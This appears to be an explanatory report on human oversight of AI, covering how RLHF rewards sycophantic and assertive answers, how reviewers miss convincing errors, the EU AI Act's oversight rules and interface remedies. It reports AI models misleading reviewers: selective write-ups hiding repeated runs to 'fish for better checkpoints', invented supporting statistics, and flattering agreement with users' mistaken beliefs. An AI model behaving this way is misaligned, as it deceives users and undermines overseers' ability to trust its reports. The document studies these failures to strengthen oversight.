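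The write-ups also described the new methods in detail, though these had little effect, and barely mentioned the earlier work the methods built on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups contained no direct falsehoods, so a reader looking for false sentences would have found nothing to reject. Readers of a model's reasoning similarly find a missing step harder to notice than a contradiction.

The evidence was in the transcripts of the models' work, where Fable 5 described the repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Epoch's researchers found the problem because they checked each result instead of relying on the write-ups. They knew the subject, had the full record and were looking for this kind of failure. Epoch did not test how many other reviewers would have caught it.

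## What does misplaced trust do to oversight as a safety measure?

A reviewer who accepts a wrong answer lets one error through, but her approval can lead to more. If a developer uses it to train the model, later versions may produce more errors of the kind she missed. Her firm or a regulator may also count her review as a safeguard and drop a precaution that would have worked better.

### How ratings become rewards

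Developers train most chatbots partly with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and in the most common version the predicted chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

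Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. None of these steps compares an answer with the facts. An error lowers the reward only if raters tend to notice it, and anything else that sways their choices, such as a confident tone, also affects the reward.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this process can turn a small bias among raters into a large one in the model. *Sycophancy* here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A larger β pushes the model harder towards high-scoring answers.

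Suppose users keep telling a model that a lease has a three-month notice period when the period is six months. At first the model agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects them. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of pairs, so its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β, so the model agrees 27% of the time if β is 1, 65% if β is 5 and 94% if β is 10. If raters had chosen the correction in 60% of pairs, the same training would have made the model correct users more often. A model that never agreed with the mistake at first would still never agree after training, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero.

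Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score answers higher for agreeing with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, then generated 64 answers that went along with it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers got a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As the researchers generated more answers per prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

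So these reward models scored the correction higher more than half the time, and training a model on their scores would make it more honest on some questions and more sycophantic on others. The overall effect depends on the mix of questions. Shapira and colleagues report only one comparison of a model before and after RLHF, and the model was more sycophantic afterwards.

They also suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, users' ratings in a chat window are riskier training data than ratings from hired strangers.

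### Raters miss errors in assertive answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines what raters overlook. In the first experiment, one group of online workers marked 900 texts for ten types of error, and another group rated the overall quality of the same texts. A refusal to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they take more work to find than a refusal does.

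In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions about style, some to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and others to sound cautious and unsure. Online workers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused to answer.

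| Style requested | Texts in which raters marked a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive texts, where the raters found the fewest. The researchers checked only 50 to 60 texts per style and knew what they were looking for, but the gap between their figure and the raters' for assertive texts is too wide for sampling error to explain. Raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. At 60 pence per pair of texts, many probably didn't, so lack of effort must explain some of the errors they missed overall. It doesn't explain why they missed more in assertive texts, unless those texts made checking seem less necessary.

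The experiment also varied how complex the language was, which helps to tell the explanations apart. If ease of reading hid errors, raters should have marked fewer in simple texts. They marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple texts and 4.4% of the complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers themselves found errors in 25.0% of the simple texts and 18.6% of the complex ones, so raters may still have missed somewhat more in the simple texts. Assertiveness had a much larger effect, which fits the belief explanation better because a confident tone, unlike short words, is a sign that a writer knows the subject.

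Raters also gave more assertive texts higher marks for quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues suggest that training on such marks makes models more assertive than their accuracy justifies. As preliminary evidence, they report that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command, which was trained differently, when raters judged their quality to be the same. But the two models came from different companies and differed in many other ways.

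### Training a model to win approval

To test whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch, researchers need to measure how well the same reviewers judge a model's work from before and after the model is trained. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested reviewers this way on two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, were given the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a short program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own tests.

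The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one that predicted how people judge arguments about such passages and one that predicted which chatbot answers the public prefers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which resembled what the students checked. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

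| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly better at the tasks, but people approved their outputs more often. When training used the reward model for arguments, people judged 58.5% of the outputs incorrectly, a higher error rate than random guessing would give.

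The reviewers put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both cases, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Neither effort nor habit can easily explain the result. A change in their opinion of the model is also an unlikely explanation, since nobody told them which version they were judging. The errors had become harder to see. Before training, the model might begin a wrong argument by defending one answer and end by defending the other, but after training it defended the same answer throughout and sometimes invented statistics to support it. Its faulty programs became harder to read and passed every test that the reviewers thought of.

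In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The reward models for the question task never saw the passage, so they could reward a correct answer only by judging how plausible the argument sounded. The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage. Chandna et al. estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. When they repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter in answer to almost every question. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

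The critics then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, but gave both models the whole passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved it. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the whole passage accounted for most of the gain.

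This greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. The original study's lead researcher replied that the missing passages matched earlier work, in which human judges could not read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help and that the paper doesn't mention the restriction.

The human results are still valid as a measurement of how those particular models affected reviewers. They show what can happen when the source of the reward can't check the facts. That condition is unrealistic for a developer who takes care to supply the evidence, but it fits a rater who has the lease and doesn't open it quite well. The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether the errors that remained after the corrected training were more convincing than before. Even if they were, reviewers might accept fewer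 of them overall. If we combine the two studies purely for illustration, wrong answers would fall from 51% to 28% of the total, while the share of those that people accept would rise from 47% to 70%. Undetected errors would then fall from about 24% of all answers to about 20%.

### Users prefer a model that takes their side

Chandna and colleagues agree that the general risk exists. They accept that commercial systems have already learned to mislead people when developers trained them on feedback from users, who, unlike hired raters, have a stake in the answer.

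In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how strong that preference is when people ask for personal advice. They first found that the 11 models they tested endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than human advisers did. Then they ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong.

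People who received the flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward the answers that distorted people's judgement most.

It is less certain how far this applies to RLHF. Each participant saw only one kind of answer, while raters usually see two side by side, and a frank answer might make the flattery next to it look insincere. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral version. Finally, the participants had no document to check the advice against, because it concerned matters such as a quarrel with a friend.

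Cheng and colleagues also varied the chatbot's style and whether people believed a person or an AI had written its answers. A warm, human-like style did not change how strongly the answers affected people's views of the conflict. People trusted the same answer more and rated it more highly when they believed a person had written it, but it did not influence them more. Its influence came mostly from its content rather than from people's beliefs about its author. This resembles the experiments in which changing people's beliefs about a model barely changed their reliance on it.

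Mitchell and colleagues describe how the same problem could arise with agents. Developers may treat a user's approval of a plan or an action as a sign of success, but a tired user approves anything that reads well, including doubtful plans that an alert user would not approve. If developers train on responses from both kinds of user, the agent could learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next user even less careful. Each step in this feedback loop has some support, since people do approve carelessly and training does amplify what raters reward. Nobody has observed the whole loop in a deployed agent, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential one.

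### Why safeguards don't simply multiply

A firm seldom relies on a human reviewer alone. It might run an automated filter over the model's outputs before she sees them. If the filter misses 10% of flaws and she misses 40%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 4% will get past both. This is correct only if the flaws that escape the filter are no harder for her than the rest. The rule that always holds is

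P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(reviewer misses | filter missed)

where the last term is the chance that she misses a flaw given that the filter has already missed it.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 flawed outputs over a year. In 800 of them the flaw is plain, like a date that contradicts the sentence before it. In the other 200 it is convincing, like a wrong notice period supported by a good argument. The filter misses 2% of the plain flaws and 42% of the convincing ones, while the reviewer misses 30% and 80%.

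| | Plain flaws | Convincing flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws the model produces | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Flaws the filter misses | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| Flaws the reviewer then misses too | 5 | 67 | 72 |

Both safeguards perform as the firm believed. The filter misses 10% of the 1,000 flaws, and the reviewer would miss 40% of a random sample of them. But she catches only 28% of the 100 flaws that get past the filter, because most of them are the kind she is bad at catching. As a result, 72 flaws reach the client instead of 40.

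Her trust in the filter can make this worse. If she checks only half of the outputs because she knows the filter has already screened them all, 86 flaws get through. The dependence then comes from her trust in the filter, not from how convincing the flaws are.

Dependence can also help when the reviewer tends to catch what the filter misses. Suppose a different reviewer negotiated the lease and remembers its terms. She is impatient with small slips and misses 45% of the plain flaws, but she misses only 20% of the convincing ones, because a good argument for three months doesn't change what she remembers. Her overall miss rate is also 40%, but only 24 flaws get past both her and the filter. A firm that wants a second safeguard should therefore look for one that misses different flaws from the first, which matters more here than a slightly better score on a general test.

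Training on human approval tends to produce the harmful kind of dependence. The model learns to avoid the obvious flaws that raters catch, but the flaws they miss remain. The reviewer who later checks the model's work is usually similar to the raters and just as easily swayed by a confident tone. Treating the training and the review as separate protections would therefore count the same human judgement twice. The figures above are invented, and there don't seem to be any published measurements of how much this dependence matters for a real combination of training, filter and reviewer.

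### Does a human reviewer still add anything?

Mitchell and colleagues still argue that agents make human oversight indispensable. An agent can combine its tools in far more ways than a developer can test beforehand, so somebody has to judge its actions while it works. Mitchell and colleagues criticize developers for assigning this job to users, who are busy with their own tasks, and for measuring success by speed and completed work without considering what users need to oversee the agent well.

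They also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that search engine users only have to judge a page, whereas agent users have to authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The comparison deserves more credit than they give it, because people quickly learn to ignore a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. However, agent users often don't find out when the agent was wrong.

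Another objection is that better training will make models trustworthy enough to need no supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that training on human preferences can't replace oversight if the preferences come from people who have stopped paying attention. This is convincing for preference training, but it doesn't apply to rewards that don't come from human opinion, such as those from a proof checker.

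Experiments on people working with AI give some idea of what a human adds. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and both together. It expressed differences as *Hedges' g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

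| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone did better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with an AI's help, but when the AI was better than they were at the task, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment in which an AI identified 73% of birds correctly, people 81%, and the two together 90%. The researchers who ran it also tested how well people could spot fake hotel reviews. There the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%,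 and the two together 69%.

This finding is discouraging for anyone hoping that people will supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but it is less relevant to safety than it seems because most of the experiments measured average performance. In the earlier example of a reviewer checking 1,000 outputs, the model was right 95% of the time and her judgements were right 88.5% of the time. She would count in a meta-analysis as reducing accuracy, even though she stopped more than half of the model's errors.

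The benchmark also tends to be slightly too high, because researchers compare the combination with whichever of the two scored higher in the same experiment, and chance partly determines which one that is. The experiments also mostly predate the widespread use of chatbots. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19) on tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image. With only 34 such results, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference from decision tasks, which make up most of oversight, was statistically significant.

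Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that participants usually had no chance to learn. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 tasks with no practice, and only ten of the papers included a condition in which people found out whether they had been right.

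Where people got this feedback, the human-AI combination did about as well as the better of the two alone (g = 0.12, with a range of −0.28 to 0.34). Without it, the combination tended to do worse (−0.17). The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice. Explanations were associated with a clear loss when people got no feedback (−0.31) and a possible gain when they did (0.30, with a range of −0.18 to 0.48). Perhaps explanations help only after people have learned which ones to believe.

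None of the experiments varied the feedback itself, so Berger and colleagues can't rule out that the experiments with feedback differed in some other way. But the pattern agrees with the experiment in which Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random. Laboratory results without feedback may therefore underestimate what an experienced reviewer could do, though they may be a fair guide to how well a property manager would do if they learned about the wrong notice period three years later.

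### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a safeguard for *high-risk* systems, such as those that firms use to select job applicants or judge who can get a loan. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

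The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of their own possible tendency to rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
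- intervene, or stop the system safely

The organisation that uses the system has a separate duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority to do it, and to give them the support they need.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Even then, the rules would not cover most of the reviewers in the experiments on language models, because the Act's list doesn't include summarising a commercial lease or ordinary programming with an agent.

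Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, but it calls for awareness of that bias, and awareness may not change much. The doctors who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had already been trained to evaluate its output critically. The article also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". A court or regulator could read that as requiring people to catch a reasonable share of errors, or it could accept a warning on the screen and a stop button as enough.

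For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 adds a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. A second reviewer helps less if she has the same weaknesses as the first. In the filter example, even if neither reviewer knew the other's decision, adding a second reviewer identical to the first would reduce the 72 missed flaws to about 55, rather than the 16 that simple multiplication would give.

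### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that these policies can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies, most of which required officials to oversee algorithms or keep the final decision for themselves, and reviewed the evidence on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for, so the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting an otherwise unacceptable algorithm by saying that an official will catch its mistakes. When the official doesn't, the agency and the vendor can blame her.

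Governments can make the multiplication error when they rely on human oversight. A government that would reject an algorithm with a 10% error rate might accept it if it believed officials would catch most of the errors. If they catch few, the public is worse off than if the oversight rule had never existed and the government had rejected the algorithm.

The argument depends on what the government would otherwise have done. If it would have used the algorithm anyway, even a weak human check probably helps a little, provided that officials don't reject too many correct results. Green's evidence also came mainly from tools such as scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and officials have little to check those scores against. Someone who can look up clause 31 can check the output more easily.

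Some scholars accept that overseers are unreliable but think better rules could help. Johann Laux, who writes on the AI Act, argues that the law should build distrust of overseers into the institutions around them, much as democracies do with officials. Mitchell and colleagues take up a proposal by Sterz and others that overseers need to be competent, motivated to do the job well and rewarded by their employer for doing so. On this view, a rule that merely puts a person in the loop is a bad one, but a rule that secured those conditions might work.

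Green would also keep people in these decisions, but he would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the purpose and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it plans. At present a firm can cite a reviewer's presence as a reason to trust its system. Under Green's rule, it would first have to test how many errors the reviewer catches. The experiments Langer and colleagues propose for testing overseers would supply that evidence, as long as they used errors that get past the firm's other safeguards, because a reviewer who catches 60% of ordinary errors may catch only 30% of those.

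## Which changes to the interface or working procedure restore scrutiny?

Some changes help people catch more errors, but the gains are modest and the experiments measured them within a single session. Making people think before they see the model's answer and giving them something they can quickly check it against have the best support. Warnings and short lessons have much weaker support.

A remedy passes the basic test if it increases the share of wrong output that people reject by more than it increases the share of right output they reject. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 lease summaries, 50 of them flawed, and a remedy raises her catch rate by 10 percentage points and her false-alarm rate by 5. The remedy passes, but she rejects about 48 more sound summaries while catching only 5 more flawed ones, so whether it is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A remedy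 can also pass merely by making her more suspicious, which lowers c, without making her better at telling flawed summaries from sound ones, which would raise d′.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified that ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. In the rest, it missed the ingredient and suggested replacing one low in carbohydrates.

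Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they gave an answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they saw it only if they clicked a button. Another group had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
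| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing raised the share of wrong suggestions that people rejected by 16 percentage points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that accuracy fell slightly when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%. The designs therefore pass the test, and the averages suggest that d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. But people who used these designs still did much worse than people without AI on the meals the AI got wrong.

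The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but they were only slightly less willing to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other evidence for a trade-off between reducing overreliance and pleasing users is that people who liked or trusted a design did worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation could arise because trusting people both like an AI and follow it.

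The researchers also worried that forcing mainly helps people who already enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, only those people clearly improved on the strictest measure, which required identifying the right ingredient and choosing the best replacement for it. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%. But both groups got much better at identifying the ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

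*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a warning that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that require them to think. This is a bigger problem for a chatbot company than for the property manager's firm, which can require her to open clause 31 and write down the notice period before the summary appears. Doing this for every term would take up most of the time the summary was meant to save, but she could do it for the three or four terms where an error would cost the client most.

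### Forcing with language models

Recent experiments with language models give less clear results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested prompts about an AI's plan. Users seem to look more closely at plans than at single actions. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

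Before giving feedback, one group of participants had to choose a step and identify an assumption behind it. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

People prompted to look for assumptions missed the fewest planted mistakes, and people prompted with the "what if" question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt, so the result doesn't show that the assumptions prompt restores scrutiny. That prompt didn't detectably increase the mental effort people reported. Users thought the "what if" prompt was more helpful, so their opinions would have been a poor guide to which one to adopt.

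Another part of the analysis is hard to interpret. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that the assumptions prompt lowered the odds of accurate feedback, compared with no prompt. They also report that people did better on the tasks with planted mistakes, although the raw results show the opposite. The analysis may have counted inaccurate feedback as a success, which would explain both findings and mean that the adjusted result favours the prompt.

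*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people review AI-written text better after doing some of the work themselves. In the study, 398 people wrote a short essay on the four-day working week from four source summaries. One group used an ordinary chatbot. Another used a chatbot that asked guiding questions but didn't write text until the person's draft contained a position and an argument for it. Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources without AI help. Four of the passages were flawed.

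Judging by the published rates, both groups found 49% of the flaws. People who had written the essay without AI found about 45%, so doing more of the thinking themselves did not make people better at finding errors. The group that had to think first judged the passages faster (17 minutes against 22), but they had spent about five minutes longer on the essay, so they saved no time overall, and they reported more effort. When they found a flaw, they were more likely to classify it correctly as misreported evidence or faulty reasoning (90% against 78%).

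Perhaps cognitive forcing works best when it leads people to form their own answer to the question the AI is answering. Someone who has decided that rice is the main source of carbohydrates will notice if the AI names something else. Someone writing an essay in favour of the four-day week has no such specific answer to compare with a passage from the AI.

*Is That Clear? (2026)* cites an experiment in which questions designed to make people reason about a model's answer helped them recognise flawed claims. The result suggests that such questions need to focus people's thinking on the answer they are reviewing.

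Designers can easily make a chatbot take more effort to use without directing that effort at the output. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people six chatbots that were deliberately awkward to use. With one, users had to draft their own reply before seeing the model's. With another, they had to hold down four keys at the corners of the keyboard to keep the reply visible. All six increased people's workload, the time they took, and their sense of ownership over what they wrote. Chen and Gero didn't measure whether people noticed more errors.

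They did find that people can get round such obstacles. One design required prompts of at least 20 words, and the researchers had to add a check for repetition because the length requirement alone was so easy to bypass. Similarly, if a firm makes reviewers type a reason for every approval, many will probably enter a stock phrase such as "looks fine".

### Disclaimers, highlights and withheld answers

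*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions right half the time.

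One group saw the advice followed by a reminder to verify it. Another saw the advice with highlights on words the model had generated with low probability. A third saw an argument that left out the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table gives the results for logic questions when the advice differed from the person's first answer, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

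| What people saw | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Highlighted uncertain words | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Argument without the answer | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.07 |

All three remedies made people reject more wrong advice. With highlighting, people also rejected much more right advice, so most of the effect was extra suspicion. The researchers measured appropriate reliance by dividing the share of right advice people accepted by the share of wrong advice they accepted. Only the disclaimer improved this measure significantly (p = 0.04). Withholding the answer looks better than highlighting, but its improvement on the measure could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

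The disclaimer's success should be treated with caution because Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons using that measure, and chance alone could easily produce one result like this. The disclaimer brought no significant improvement on the jars. The positive result also differs from Liao and Sundar's finding that a warning icon didn't lower trust, though their icon accompanied health claims and they measured credibility and trust. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a fixed warning over time. The property manager is unlikely to open clause 31 because of small print she has already seen under 500 summaries.

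The jar experiment shows most clearly how a remedy can reduce overreliance without improving judgement. When people had to do the last calculation themselves, the share who completely ignored bad advice rose from 15% to 43%, but the share who completely ignored good advice also rose, from 9% to 33%. These figures give a d′, a measure of how well people distinguished good advice from bad, of about 0.3 in both cases. Many people apparently decided that the advice wasn't worth the arithmetic. Those who had to do the calculation also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate, as people who saw it in full.

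Highlighting could also miss errors, because it marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and these are not necessarily the claims most likely to be false. If three months is the usual notice period for leases in a model's training data, the model might assign "three" a high probability even when the lease in question has a different period, and the error would not be highlighted. People who saw highlights also found the advice less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it without highlights did.

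Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing any advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing, so the experiment tested what each remedy adds to that procedure. People who saw ordinary advice still adopted 56% of the wrong answers that contradicted their own.

### Links that people rarely open

Sources can make answers much quicker to check, and Kim and colleagues found that they helped people reject wrong answers. But people rarely use them unless something prompts them to.

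Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Some answers came with one or five numbered citations, and for some participants the researchers replaced the real citations with ones from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. That figure overstates careful checking, because it counts anyone who moved the mouse over a number to see the web address.

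Ding and colleagues report that citations raised people's trust in answers, though five citations raised it no more than one did. Even random citations had some effect, but it disappeared when people checked them. Answers with random citations that people had checked scored 7.55 out of 10 for trust, about the same as answers with no citations (7.73). An unchecked citation can therefore do harm, because it reassures the reader whether or not it supports the answer.

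Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, found that students rarely inspected references even when their task was to judge accuracy. Twelve students evaluated answers from nine chat systems. For every system, they hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. They inspected ChatGPT's references most, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. They still rated their satisfaction with most systems above 4 out of 5.

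An expression of doubt may prompt people to check an answer's source. In a pilot reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025), a chatbot began some answers with "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source for 70% of these answers and 30% of the others. After opening the source, they accepted 58% of answers when the source supported the claim and 16% when it was about something else.

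The pilot had only six participants, and some of its figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that when people hadn't opened the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of answers with a supporting one, although they had little way of telling the two apart. The pilot also can't show whether checking helped people find wrong answers. By design, half of the chatbot's answers were right whether their source was supporting or unrelated, so an unrelated source was no evidence that an answer was wrong, although in ordinary use it usually would be some evidence.

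A compulsory check doesn't rely on the user's curiosity, and Liao and Sundar's compulsory button lowered trust in false health claims. A firm could also show reviewers the evidence without requiring a click. The property manager's summary, for example, could display the text of clause 31 beside the notice period. The display would have to copy the text directly from the lease, because a model that misread the clause might also misquote it.

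*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes that agents report, with every consequential choice, the condition under which they would have chosen differently. An agent merging two versions of a file might report that it kept the newer one because the older one still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists. A reviewer can open the older version to check this. If the agent reports only that it "resolved the conflict", she can do little except approve.

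Lumbroso illustrates the proposal with examples from his own work but doesn't measure how many errors it would help people catch. A model can also invent a plausible condition, so a reviewer still has to test it. The proposal at least gives her something specific to test, which most explanations don't.

### Lessons and planted errors

Training is cheap and popular with regulators, but there is little evidence that it works. Aydin (2025), in *Think First, Verify Always*, gave 76 people a three-minute lesson on thinking for themselves before consulting AI and on checking important claims independently. Another 75 people had a lesson of the same length on passwords, backups and software updates. Both groups then took an 18-question quiz on handling situations involving AI, such as verifying an important message. The first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%, a difference too large to attribute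 to chance.

The quiz closely matched the lesson, so this may show only that people remembered advice they had heard minutes earlier. On the questions about recognising threats such as AI-written phishing, the lesson made no significant difference (62.0% against 57.8%). Aydin didn't have people review a model's work and didn't test them again later, so the study doesn't show whether the lesson restores scrutiny.

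Longer courses don't guarantee careful review either. The doctors who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations had taken a 20-hour course. The property manager could likewise take a course, learn that models misread leases, and still not check clause 31.

Practice with feedback taught the students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues to ignore a bad advisor, but it also made them more likely to follow a good advisor when it was wrong. When a model is right 98% of the time, accurate feedback mostly gives reviewers more reason to stop checking.

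Airport screeners face a similar problem, because most bags are harmless and a screener might go for years without seeing a bomb. Airports therefore use *threat image projection*, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and explosives into X-ray images of real bags. The screener learns straight away whether she has spotted one. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested a related method in laboratory searches. Short periods of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a sensible threshold for reporting a target during later periods when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

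Planting errors changes how readily people report errors more than how well they recognise them, but it can still help a lot. If it returned the more trusting reviewer in the earlier example to her old threshold, her catch rate would rise from 40% to 60% with no change in d′, though she would also raise more false alarms.

A law firm or property company could replace one summary in thirty with an altered copy and tell the reviewer about the change after she had made her decision. This would take about 3% more time and would also let the company measure how often she catches the alterations. The software would have to keep altered copies from reaching clients.

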